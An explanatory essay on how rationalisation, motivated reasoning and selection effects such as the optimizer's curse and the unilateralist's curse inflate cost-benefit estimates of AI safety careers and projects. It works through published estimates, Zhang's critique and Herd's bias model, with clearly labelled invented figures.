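# Rationalisation and wishful thinking in cost-benefit estimates of AI safety work

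## What an estimate of AI safety work contains, and where a wish can enter

AI safety work aims to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely, especially catastrophic harm. Some of it is technical research, such as developing tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. Other people in the field train new researchers or advise governments and companies on policy. All of this work creates jobs, and people have to decide whether to take them.

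A cost-benefit estimate of AI safety work puts a number on what the work achieves and compares it with what the work costs. The people who make these estimates often want a particular answer. A student may hope that the career she has in mind is worth it, a charity may be assessing its own programme, and a funder may have backed the field for years. Rationalisation and wishful thinking are two ways that such a wish can change the estimate.

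Many of the estimates come from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and are posted on the movement's forum or on LessWrong, a related discussion site. An early example, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, gave readers an interactive tool for estimating the probability that joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe. Organisations and, more recently, economists have also made estimates. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it choose between programmes for recruiting and training researchers. Most direct discussion of bias in these estimates is also in forum posts and organisations' own models, while the stronger experimental evidence comes from other fields.

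### The chain of factors

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people is worth ten lives in expectation, although 99 times out of 100 it saves nobody. For safety work the usual calculation runs:

probability of catastrophe × share of it the work removes × value at stake ÷ cost

The result is a cost-effectiveness estimate, the expected benefit of a project divided by its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, that a $10 million project removes one ten-thousandth of that probability, and that 8 billion lives are at stake. The project saves 40,000 lives in expectation, at $250 each. If it removes only one ten-millionth, the cost rises to $250,000 per life, and nobody has measurements to determine which share is closer to the truth.

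*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, shows one way people arrive at a figure for that share. The student found only one framework, in which the risk falls by a fixed percentage each time the field's total research effort doubles, and chose 5 percent because a forum commenter had suggested 5 to 10. The comment appears to be one posted under an older career estimate, Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), where the commenter offered the range only as a supposition. Four years later, 5 percent was the default in a calculator that valued a safety career at about $5 million a year in donations to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. The student acknowledged that the parameter has no empirical basis.

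An economist working from official statistics runs into the same gap. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) roughly estimates the fraction of national income a country should spend on reducing this risk by multiplying three numbers. The first is the effectiveness of spending, set at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The second is the risk itself, set at 1 percent. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, set at 180 times a year's consumption, based on the $10 million at which US agencies commonly value a life. Their product is 1.8 percent of national income. Jones's printed equation has question marks after the effectiveness and the risk, but not after the value of life.

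Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the unknowns drawn from ranges. The average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. (One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).) But in 33.1 percent of the runs the optimal spending was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. The share of zeros depends on the ranges Jones chose. When he raised the ceiling on the risk from 2 to 10 percent, the share of zeros fell to 12.8 percent.

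The value at stake depends partly on a moral choice about whose lives count. Jones's main case leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the far future. The student counted about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, after discounting for the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity first.

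An estimate also depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. The Center for AI Safety's models define benefit this way, as expected research with the programme minus expected research without it. They measure research in years, weighted by the researcher's type and ability and by the relevance of the topic. The modellers therefore don't have to guess how research turns into lower risk, but they still have to make other guesses, such as how the value of research changes over time. They assume it falls by 20 percent with each year of delay, so one research year today equals about six done eight years from now, roughly when today's undergraduates would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the value rises by 20 percent a year would equate one research year today with 0.23 of a year done then. The choice between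 these assumptions makes a 26-fold difference to how good a student programme looks, and the modellers published the comparison themselves.

For a single career, the counterfactual question is whether someone equally good would have taken the job. The student estimated that 30 percent of the work would not have happened otherwise, and described the figure as a judgment call.

### One estimate, two answers

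An estimate that a contributor posted on LessWrong in April 2026 is short enough to follow line by line. The author wanted to know what an hour of safety work is worth, spent a couple of hours on the problem, and worked out a low case and a median case. (An intended high case, with humanity surviving until the heat death of the universe, broke the calculator.)

In the low case, 8.3 billion people have 40 years left each and extinction comes in 30, so preventing it would save 10 years per person, or 83 billion life-years. In the median case, they have 60 years left each and extinction comes in 10, so preventing it would save 50 years per person, or 415 billion life-years. People born in the meantime bring that total to about 500 billion.

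| Input | Low case | Median case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years that could be saved | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Reduction in risk if it works | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Researchers who share the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Life-years per researcher | 830 | 5 million | about 6,000 |

The arithmetic is 83 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 in the low case and 500 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 2,500 in the median case. Two guesses about how well the research will go account for a factor of 250 in the 6,000-fold gap between the results. Census figures give the number of people alive, but no data settle those two guesses, the date of extinction or the future size of the field. The work is also spread over 20 years in the low case and five in the median case, so the gap per year of work is about 24,000-fold.

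In the low case, a year of safety work saves about one life, which the author notes is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to effective charities. In the median case, a researcher saves a life every five minutes and ought to earn £62.5 million a year. Readers can therefore pick the case that supports what they already want, whether that is to pursue the career or to leave it, without making an arithmetic error. The post does show both cases, and the author said in the comments that the error bars were gigantic.

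Shading is a less obvious way for a wish to affect an estimate than choosing a column. It means setting an uncertain input toward the wanted answer while keeping it within its plausible range. Because the inputs are multiplied together, five inputs that are each 50% too high make the result about 7.6 times as high as it should be, and a critic who checks them one at a time may find nothing to object to.

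Two features of this estimate leave extra room for wishful thinking. First, it has no entry for the probability of catastrophe. That is fine if the 5 percent means five percentage points off the risk. But if it means a twentieth of whatever the risk is, the estimate treats extinction without the work as certain, and a reader who puts the risk at 10 percent should divide the answer by ten. Second, the headcount depends on whose work counts as safety research. A commenter asked whether most safety researchers are working on product safety, and the author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 people do worthwhile work can adjust for it. But replacing 2,500 with 200 while leaving the field's total unchanged raises the figure to 62.5 million life-years each, so researchers who dismiss their colleagues' work make their own look more valuable.

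Both results are also averages, but a person choosing a career needs the marginal impact, which is what one more researcher or dollar adds. A commenter objected to Taylor's estimate in 2022 that the chance of 500 people averting disaster is probably much more than half the chance of 1,000 people doing so, so dividing the field's success by its headcount overstates what a newcomer adds.

The doubling rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose each doubling of the field, from one researcher up to 1,000, removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. After about ten doublings, the field has removed about 40 percent of the original risk, an average of 0.04 percent per researcher. The next person to join removes about 0.0044 percent, a ninth of the average. If only 30 percent of that person's work would not have been done otherwise, they remove about a thirtieth of the average. Taylor accepted the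 objection and added a correction to the spreadsheet. Another commenter doubted that anyone can know the shape of the curve, since a large organisation may manage what no individual could, in which case an extra person might add more than the average. This is a fair point, and it makes the shape of the curve another input that is open to judgement.

### Ways of getting it wrong

People use several words interchangeably for mistakes that make an estimate too favourable. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A director runs a course that turns 30 programmers a year into safety researchers, and a funder has asked her what it achieves.

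Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. The director likes her graduates, hopes they will stay in the field, and, with no argument for the figure, puts the chance that they will still be there in five years at 80 percent.

Motivated reasoning is broader and usually involves real investigation. Wanting a conclusion affects which evidence she looks for, how she judges it or when she stops looking, and she usually doesn't notice. Suppose she surveys the graduates and 25 of the 30 credit the course with their change of career. She records the result without checking it further. If only five had done so, she would have asked whether the survey question was badly worded, though it may have been badly worded in either case.

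In rationalisation, the decision comes before the reasons. The director has already signed the lease for next year's course when she opens the spreadsheet, and she uses it to justify the lease. Her figures might turn out to be right, but they played no part in her decision.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can occur without a wish. Suppose the funder has an adviser who is convinced that such courses fail but would be delighted to be wrong. He remembers the graduates who left for ordinary software jobs and forgets the ones who stayed, so his estimate comes out too low.

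Deliberate exaggeration differs from all of these because the person knows the stated estimate is too high. The director believes that ten graduates owe their careers to the course but writes twenty in the grant application. Asking her to reflect on her biases won't help, because her private estimate isn't the problem. A commenter under the student's post argued that people who exaggerate the impact of their safety work can leave the world worse off than if they had done nothing.

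The student's post contains a real example of plain error. It credited Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, with a 0.75 percent probability of AI catastrophe, but a member of the group wrote in to say that their 2022 figure was 25 percent. In a correction dated 18 May 2026, the student could not say where 0.75 had come from, and guessed that they had failed to double-check while using an AI model to find sources. The post's figure was 33 times too low, which made safety work look less valuable.

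### When an error is a bias

An error is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Errors amount to a bias only if they lean one way on average, so that they don't cancel out over many estimates. The student's wrong figure is a single error, which isn't enough to show bias. The student may have wanted a deliberately sceptical estimate and not rechecked a low number because it suited that aim, or may have been in a hurry. We can't tell which from one case, and the same is true of any single estimate that turns out too high.

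When estimates are products of guesses, their measured bias also depends on whether errors are compared as ratios or in lives saved. Suppose one analyst overestimates a project's value tenfold and another underestimates an equally good project tenfold. The errors cancel as ratios, but the average of the two estimates in lives saved is about five times the true value. A funder who adds up such estimates gets too large a total even if no analyst was thinking wishfully.

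Nobody can observe how much a project lowered the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can check the final estimate directly. Researchers can still check some of its inputs, such as how many of a training programme's graduates stayed in research. They can also see whether a second analyst with nothing to gain arrives at a lower estimate, and test in experiments whether people's estimates change when they are given a reason to want a particular answer.

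People interpret that kind of evidence differently. Some critics within effective altruism think that people's motives inflate estimates throughout the movement. Others think selection could produce the same inflation even among honest estimators, because optimists are the ones who join a field, and because the project with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, since errors helped it rank first (the optimizer's curse). People also disagree about whether estimates are too high or too low, since some may want a reason to stay out of the field, and an author who fears looking gullible may set every input too low. Those who agree that estimates run high have not settled whether writing them down in advance or giving them to an outside reviewer makes them more accurate.

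## The view that motive pushes estimates upward

*The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) makes the best-known case that motives inflate estimates across the effective altruism movement. Zhang worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, so he was criticising his colleagues and himself. He argues that people put most of their effort into finding reasons for what they hope is true, and that those with the strongest hopes are also the ones who publish (a separate effect that doesn't depend on motive). He says estimates therefore lean one way instead of scattering around the truth. He applied this mainly to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, which covers much of the case for AI safety), movement building, and the choice of new projects and causes, and to a lesser extent to animal welfare.

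### A consultant rereads his own paper

Zhang's main example is a consultant's comment on a blog post about conflicts of interest in science. In the 1990s the consultant worked for a startup that was developing a medical device, and he published a cost-effectiveness analysis of the device. He says that nobody pressured him and that his contract let him publish without showing the company a draft. But the company also paid him generously, bought him dinners and sent him to pleasant places.

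About ten years after the work ended, on good terms, he looked at the paper again. He found that he had favoured the device in almost every choice he made about the study's design and its inputs. Each choice favoured it only slightly, but together they had turned what he called his base case into something closer to a best case. Peer reviewers missed the bias because each estimate was reasonable on its own. He had missed it too, and had believed at the time that he was being objective.

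The consultant described such analyses as full of "forking paths", a phrase statisticians use for choices that could have gone another way. Gelman and Loken explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs a single analysis, without searching for a particular result, can still mislead, because different data would have led to different choices. The consultant could likewise have biased his estimate without trying a dozen versions of his model and keeping the best, simply by settling each doubt with the same mild preference.

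This is one person's recollection. Nobody redid the analysis, so we don't know how large the error was or whether the device was worth buying anyway. He also can't show that the money caused the error, since he may have come to like the product. But he had no obvious reason to make the admission, and the mechanism he describes is easy to check with arithmetic.

The director in the earlier example runs a course that trains 30 programmers a year for safety research. Suppose the course costs $1 million. All the figures below are invented.

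| Input | Neutral guess | Shaded guess |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who take a safety job | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those who needed the course to get there | 30% | 36% |
| Years they stay | 5 | 6 |
| Output compared with an average researcher's | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of their work that bears on catastrophe | 50% | 60% |
| Share of the risk that a year of such work removes | 1 in 10 million | 1.2 in 10 million |
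| Probability of catastrophe | 5% | 6% |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion | 9.6 billion |
| **Expected lives saved** | **225** | **967** |

Multiplying eight shaded guesses, each 20 percent above the neutral one, gives a result 4.3 times the neutral result (1.2 to the power of eight). The estimated cost per life therefore falls from about $4,400 to about $1,000.

Honest errors of the same size distort the result much less. If each input were equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, and the errors were independent, most of them would cancel. The result would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, and all eight inputs would be too high in about 1 in 256 estimates.

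Shading an input by twenty percent is also modest for this subject, where plausible guesses about how much risk a year of research removes differ by factors of hundreds. Someone who triples two such inputs can stay within the plausible range and still inflate the estimate twice as much as the shading in the table does.

### Whether AI safety has the conditions for strong bias

Zhang expected motivated reasoning to be worst in communities where people have ideological reasons to believe an answer before they examine the evidence, where feedback is poor and people gain little from being right, and where members seldom meet respected outsiders who disagree. He thought effective altruism did badly on all of these criteria. He also admitted that his list was one-sided because it left out features in the movement's favour, such as its habit of open argument, and that his view of the overall balance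 rested on 10 to 20 minutes of reflection.

People in AI safety have the prior commitment, since they tend to join the field because they already think the work matters, and their salaries and friendships then come to depend on it. A commenter objected that effective altruists win status by arguing well against popular views, so they have a motive to dissent. Zhang replied that his own commitments lay deeper than any particular view. He wanted it to be true that a person can predictably do a great deal of good, and he leaned toward thinking that good comes from things he and his friends are good at, such as being clever and making money. His reply applies fairly well to AI safety. Readers may reward a programmer for arguing that one research agenda is better than another, but a programmer who concludes that programmers have little to offer would have reason to leave the field.

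Funders are in a different position because they can move their money. Another commenter, who assessed AI projects for funding, reported finding nearly every one about as likely to do harm as good, and so mostly backed indirect work such as producing knowledge and training people. The doubt still partly applies to training, since its value depends on what the graduates go on to do. Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy, the funder most of the movement then depended on, did better than other organisations, partly because its staff had less ego invested in any one project.

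Poor feedback is the clearest problem. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) applies a test from a 2009 review by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who began with opposing views of expert intuition. They concluded that intuition can be trusted only when the expert has an environment with stable regularities, plenty of practice, and fast, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters have all three, while stock-pickers and clinical psychologists do not. Herd, who studied the brain basis of bias before moving to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), puts the broad questions of alignment in the same group as stock-picking. He points out that even forecasters with excellent records learned their skill on questions that had answers, and there are no past AI catastrophes to practise on.

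Feedback is worst for the inputs that affect the estimate most. The director will learn in five years how many graduates stayed, but she won't be embarrassed if she overstates the share of the risk that their research removes.

It is harder to say whether AI safety lacks respected dissenters. The field has fierce internal disagreements. Herd contrasts Joe Carlsmith, who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent in 2022 and later raised it to 10, with Nate Soares, who put it above 90 percent. But both have worked on the problem for years, and neither is likely to argue that the work achieves nothing. That argument comes mostly from outside the field and is often made badly. *Motivation gaps*, an essay by a self-described critic of AI existential risk, concedes that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy and very unlikely to persuade a believer. If that is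 right, insiders have good reasons to dismiss most of the criticism they meet, and they seldom have to face a better version.

### What a very large value at stake adds

Suppose a funder will support any project that saves lives at $5,000 each or less. A project that costs $1 million has to save 200 lives in expectation. With 8 billion lives at stake, it needs to lower the probability of catastrophe by one part in 40 million. If the funder also counts future people, and uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10^52 possible lives, the project needs to lower the probability by only 2 parts in 10^50. Nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from zero, or show that a reading group or a documentary falls short of it, so almost any project passes, including the one the applicant already wanted to do.

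A commenter under Zhang's post described noticing this in their own thinking. The commenter had taken up consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes, and later noticed how convenient it had become. They had used it to justify eating more animal products, because abstaining used up willpower that could go into important work, and refusing face-to-face requests for money, because the money would do more good elsewhere. They had never checked whether these trade-offs were real, and nearly all of their rough cost-benefit analyses had come out as they hoped. The commenter now saw longtermists using "a small chance X helps" to defend work they wanted to do anyway.

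Others replied that the logic does not justify this. Someone who cares only about securing a very good future still has to find the action that raises its probability most, which is as hard as ever. This is correct, and the slogan is most tempting to someone who has stopped comparing safety projects with each other. When a funder makes that comparison, the value at stake appears in both estimates and cancels out. But if someone compares a safety project with malaria nets, or with a quieter job, the huge number appears on only one side and settles the matter before anyone has examined the project.

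The multiplication also depends on an unstated assumption that cutting extinction risk now by one percentage point adds one percentage point to the probability of the whole long future. But a civilisation that survives this century can still die out in a later one. If the risk of extinction afterwards stays at 0.1 percent a year, the expected future lasts about a thousand years, and most of Bostrom's 10^52 lives drop out of the calculation. Someone who wants a large estimate can assume, perhaps without noticing, that the later risk falls to almost nothing.

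### Herd's model of compounding bias

The consultant's errors accumulated across the inputs of a model, but Herd thinks errors also accumulate in a person's thinking before they build one. On his account, the brain learns from reward, and correct answers are rewarding on average, but so are comfortable ones and ones that friends approve of. When a thought threatens a valued belief, the brain predicts an unpleasant admission and a lot of rework, so the person's attention moves away from the thought before they have consciously considered it. For example, he says that fear of writing the article badly kept him from writing it, and that it took him a while to recognise this as motivated reasoning.

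Herd divides belief formation into four stages, in which a person chooses a framing for the question, selects evidence, evaluates it and remembers it. He then counts each stage again for the influence of people one trusts, who went through the same stages with their own biases. Carlsmith and Soares illustrate the framing stage. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six things that must all happen for disaster to occur, which tends to produce a low estimate of the risk. Soares lists three things that must all go right to avoid disaster, and this framing tends to produce a high estimate. Herd can make the two framings agree, but says it takes deliberate work.

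He gives each stage a Bayes factor, a number that multiplies the odds of a belief. The factor normally comes from evidence, but here it comes from bias. A belief held at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of 2 makes the odds 2 to 1, or 67 percent. His four columns describe four kinds of thinker.

| Stage | Very careful debiaser | Careful about selecting evidence | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
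|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Framing, social | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting, social | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluating, social | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering, social | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Product | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
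| After adjustment | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
| What a 50% belief becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

The second column is Herd's caricature of an average scientist, who reads both sides but is attached to a favourite framing. The third is the average participant in a psychology experiment. If the evidence justifies 50 percent, the scientist ends up at 69 percent and the participant at 86 percent.

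Herd says repeatedly that these numbers are rough, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Several have no data behind them. He calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess", and he got the social rows by assuming that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. Without the framing and social rows, the scientist goes from 50 to 56 percent and the typical thinker from 50 to 66. These errors are much smaller but still worth correcting.

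The two middle columns differ only in the rows for selecting evidence, so those rows account for the whole difference between 69 and 86 percent. The 1.9 comes from a meta-analysis of experiments in which people chose what to read, usually from a list of titles. It found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of material that agreed with them, which Herd takes to mean almost twice as many pieces for as against. But the ratio of articles read doesn't determine how far the evidence shifts the odds. Suppose every article is independent and shifts the odds by a factor of 1.1. Reading two in favour and one against shifts them by 1.1 overall, while reading twenty in favour and ten against shifts them by 2.6. If the extra articles repeat the first one, a sensible reader's odds don't shift at all. So the true factor could be well below 1.9 or well above it.

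People rate congenial evidence about 12 percent better. For his evaluation factor, Herd similarly assumes that this shifts the odds by 12 percent, but nobody has shown that differences on a rating scale convert to odds this way.

Biases at different stages don't always push the same way, so Herd applies a correlation of 0.7 in the adjustment row. He describes this as multiplying the total by 0.7, but his figures fit 1 + 0.7 × (total − 1), which shrinks only the part of the factor above 1. The spreadsheet's formula is better, because under plain multiplication a person with no bias would have a factor of 0.7, which would turn a 50 percent belief into 41 percent. Plain multiplication would hardly change the middle columns, giving 67 and 86 percent, but it would lower the very careful debiaser's figure from 58 to 52 percent.

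Herd's choice of a 50 percent belief makes the effect look milder than it would be in many AI safety estimates. Multiplying the odds by 6.6 raises 50 percent to 87 percent (Herd's table rounds down), which is less than double, but it raises 1 percent to more than 6 percent. One of the estimates in the previous section used 1 percent as its low-case chance that the field's research works, and a bias in that figure would inflate the estimated lives saved by almost the same factor. Because the model relies on guesswork, it can't be used to establish how large the bias is, but it still makes it hard to dismiss a bias on the grounds that each part of it is small.

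### Objections, and Zhang's second thoughts

Zhang considered several reasons not to worry about motivated reasoning even if it is common. One was that people might make so many other mistakes that this one hardly matters. He replied that he found it very implausible that even ten other errors were as important. Another was that the bias might distort only beliefs that have no bearing on doing good, as a preference for statements that rhyme might. He replied that motivated reasoning affects exactly the judgements the movement exists to make, about where to give and where to work. The first reply is only an intuition about the relative size of errors. The second seems right, at least for anyone whose salary depends on the estimate.

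Zhang gave more weight to the reply that a predictable bias is harmless because readers can discount it. If every estimate were 4.3 times too high, a funder could divide them all by 4.3, and the bias would not have affected the ranking of projects. Zhang accepted that discounting helps, but said that it takes effort and that nobody can predict the size of the bias well enough.

An example with invented figures supports his point. One project would save 100 lives, and its mildly hopeful staff claim 150. Another would save 40, and its very hopeful staff claim 172. A funder who knows that estimates run about three times too high divides both claims by three, gets 50 and 57, and backs the worse project. To do better, the funder would have to judge how hopeful each team is. A commenter proposed something like this, discounting each organisation's estimates according to its motives, and predicted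 that it would cause a lot of offence.

A different commenter suspected that some organisations just aren't very good, in which case the problem is incompetence and a campaign against bias wouldn't fix it. The commenter also argued that bold new projects need leaders who believe in them beyond the evidence. Zhang replied to the first point that incompetence should produce noise, with mistakes in both directions, and he doubted that anyone would find as many mistakes that made projects look worse as mistakes that made them look better. But he called this an empirical question, and he had not counted. He claimed only that the cases he had seen were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning, which is a weak claim if other explanations predict the same cases. As for bold leaders, a founder may well need unreasonable confidence to keep going, but it doesn't follow that a funder should adopt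 the founder's estimate.

A year later, Zhang criticised his own post more harshly. He said it treated effective altruists as if they all reasoned as one, although a small number of people make the most important decisions and few if any of his examples came from them. It also criticised things people did, when the movement's larger failing was arguably what it didn't do. He knew of no clearer thinking or better decisions that had resulted from the post, so he thought it had probably not been worth the time to write or read. He partly defended himself on the first two points, saying that outsiders can't easily criticise private reasoning or projects that never happen.

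One reader thought Zhang was too hard on himself, since eleven other forum posts had cited the critique and it might have slightly influenced many people who never wrote to tell him. Zhang disagreed. He thought the movement was small enough that he would have heard of at least one large change, and that citations would only add to the waste if they improved nobody's thinking.

The post's small effect is not evidence that it was wrong, since a community full of motivated reasoners might applaud a critique of motivated reasoning without changing its behaviour. His complaint about treating the movement as one mind is a stronger objection to the argument. A student choosing a career, a director defending her course and a grantmaker with fifty applications want different answers from an estimate, so we learn little about the other two from evidence that one of them skews the inputs.

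## The view that selection inflates estimates without any motive

Even if a grantmaker judges fifty applications fairly and has no favourite, she will probably overestimate the value of the projects she funds. She hears only from people who thought their projects were worth proposing, and she funds the ones that look best. If she turns a project down, its founders can ask a more hopeful funder. Each step favours projects whose value has been overestimated, even if nobody wanted a particular answer.

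### Who joins and who speaks

Zhang's critique cited a friend in trading, who had pointed out that almost all the start-ups entering cryptocurrency made business sense only if bitcoin had a good chance of rising at least fivefold. People who expected less had no reason to found one, so even if everyone's guesses about bitcoin were right on average, the founders' guesses would be well above the average. Zhang thought the same was true of effective altruist organisations, whose staff believe in their work and produce much of the advice that recommends it as a career.

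Some invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose a career in safety research saves ten lives, and a thousand people estimate the number honestly. Their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds are within a factor of three of the truth. Each person could save 30 lives by taking an ordinary job and donating, so they join the field only if their estimate is above 30. About 160 people join, and a typical estimate among them is 53 lives, more than five times the truth. A survey of everyone in the field would also give too high a number, because the people with low estimates work elsewhere.

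If the career really saved 100 lives, about 860 of the thousand would join, and their typical estimate would be about 130, only a third too high. Selection therefore inflates estimates most when the work is worth least, because only people who greatly overestimate its value then choose it. In practice, people also join for the salary or because they like the problems, which weakens the link between their estimates and their choices.

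People who look into a safety project and find it unremarkable seldom write about it, so readers hear mostly from enthusiasts and a few determined critics.

### Picking the highest estimate

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper's title is their name for this effect.

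The winning project has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best. The truly best project's estimate equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the winner's true value. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can affect which project wins.

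Suppose a funder chooses the project with the highest estimate from ten equally good projects, and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero. Each estimate has a 93.3 percent chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The chance that all ten fall below that threshold is 0.933 to the power of ten, or about half. The chosen project is therefore overestimated by more than 1.5 standard deviations about half the time, and by 1.54 on average. If each project would save 100 lives and the standard deviation of the error is 40, the funder expects about 162 lives on average from the chosen project and gets 100.

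The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an illustration from the 2006 paper in which the overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options. It is about 2 with thirty options and 2.5 with a hundred. Doubling the size of the errors therefore increases the overestimate more than doubling the number of applications a funder considers.

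Real differences between projects reduce the problem. If the true values of three projects are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the funder picks the best project 73 percent of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in a simulation. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures after a consultant spotted the mistake.

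Errors that all the projects share, such as an overestimated probability of catastrophe, don't contribute to the curse because they leave the ranking unchanged, and correcting for selection won't remove them. Estimates for safety projects often use the same guesses about catastrophe, so the curse can explain less of the inflation when a funder compares these projects with one another than when the funder compares safety work with something else.

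The same problem occurs in A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that show different users different versions of a product. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the estimated effects of the versions companies launch are often too high. The people running these tests may well have favourites, but the estimates come from measurements, so choosing the versions with the best results can inflate the estimates without any wishful thinking.

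### When anyone can go ahead

A project can also go ahead because one person out of many thinks it is a good idea. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model a group of people who all care only about the common good. Each person estimates the value of the same project with an independent, unbiased error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

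Suppose the project is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the estimation error. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it is beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50 percent for four people, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a historical example, since many people could have done it and only one had to. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm.

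AI safety has projects of this kind. Publishing a method for drawing a dangerous ability out of an AI system might help defenders, or it might help attackers. If five teams have the method and four keep it to themselves, the fifth can still publish, and the paper will give the fifth team's estimate of the benefits. Similarly, a tenth funder may accept a project that nine others rejected. The grantmaker in the previous section who found nearly every AI project about as likely to do harm as good would have particular reason to worry about this.

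Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their reasoning, hold a majority vote, or go ahead only if their estimate is well above zero. If the true values of possible projects are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations with two people and 1 with four. They also acknowledge the objection that many valuable acts in history were unilateral, which *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up. For example, a vote among Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have stopped him from leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is a reason not to make everyone wait for a majority, but the person who goes ahead is still likely to have overestimated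 the project's value.

### Moving the estimate toward the typical project

The usual correction for selection combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder believed about such projects before seeing this estimate. The prior has a mean (how good a typical project is) and a variance (how much projects really differ). Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If both the prior and the errors follow normal curves, the corrected estimate is:

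prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

where k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

When errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, k is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. When errors are much larger than those differences, k is close to 0 and the funder should treat the project as roughly typical.

Since the value of projects can differ by large factors, it is easier to work on a log10 scale, where each step of 1 means ten times as much. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, so that about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of three of the typical one. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, so estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. Then k is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A project with an estimate of 100 times the typical value is 2 steps above typical, and the correction leaves 0.4 of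 a step. Ten to the power of 0.4 is about 2.5, so the funder should expect the project to be about 2.5 times as good as a typical one. (This is the median. The average is about 4.3 times the typical value, because the chance of a very large result pulls it up.)

The correction can also change which project ranks first. Suppose a malaria project's estimate is only 10 times the typical value, but its error is 0.25 instead of 1. Its k is then 0.8, and its corrected estimate is 6.3 times the typical value, which beats the safety project's 2.5. A commenter on the forum thread *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* thought that people are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people, and worried that a funder who compares raw estimates could therefore predictably choose the wrong one.

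If the prior and the error sizes are right, and the funder corrects every estimate before ranking them, the top-ranked option will no longer fall short of its estimate on average. Statisticians can sometimes work out the prior variance from the estimates themselves. Real differences and independent errors both spread the estimates out, so if the estimates have a variance of 1.25 and the errors account for 1, the real differences account for 0.25. This is the basic idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar solution that its author published a year after theirs, which was cited only three times in 20 years.

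### Karnofsky's argument and the choice of prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for this kind of correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors multiplying several rough guesses and giving to whichever charity gets the highest number. Some of them had told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be best, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

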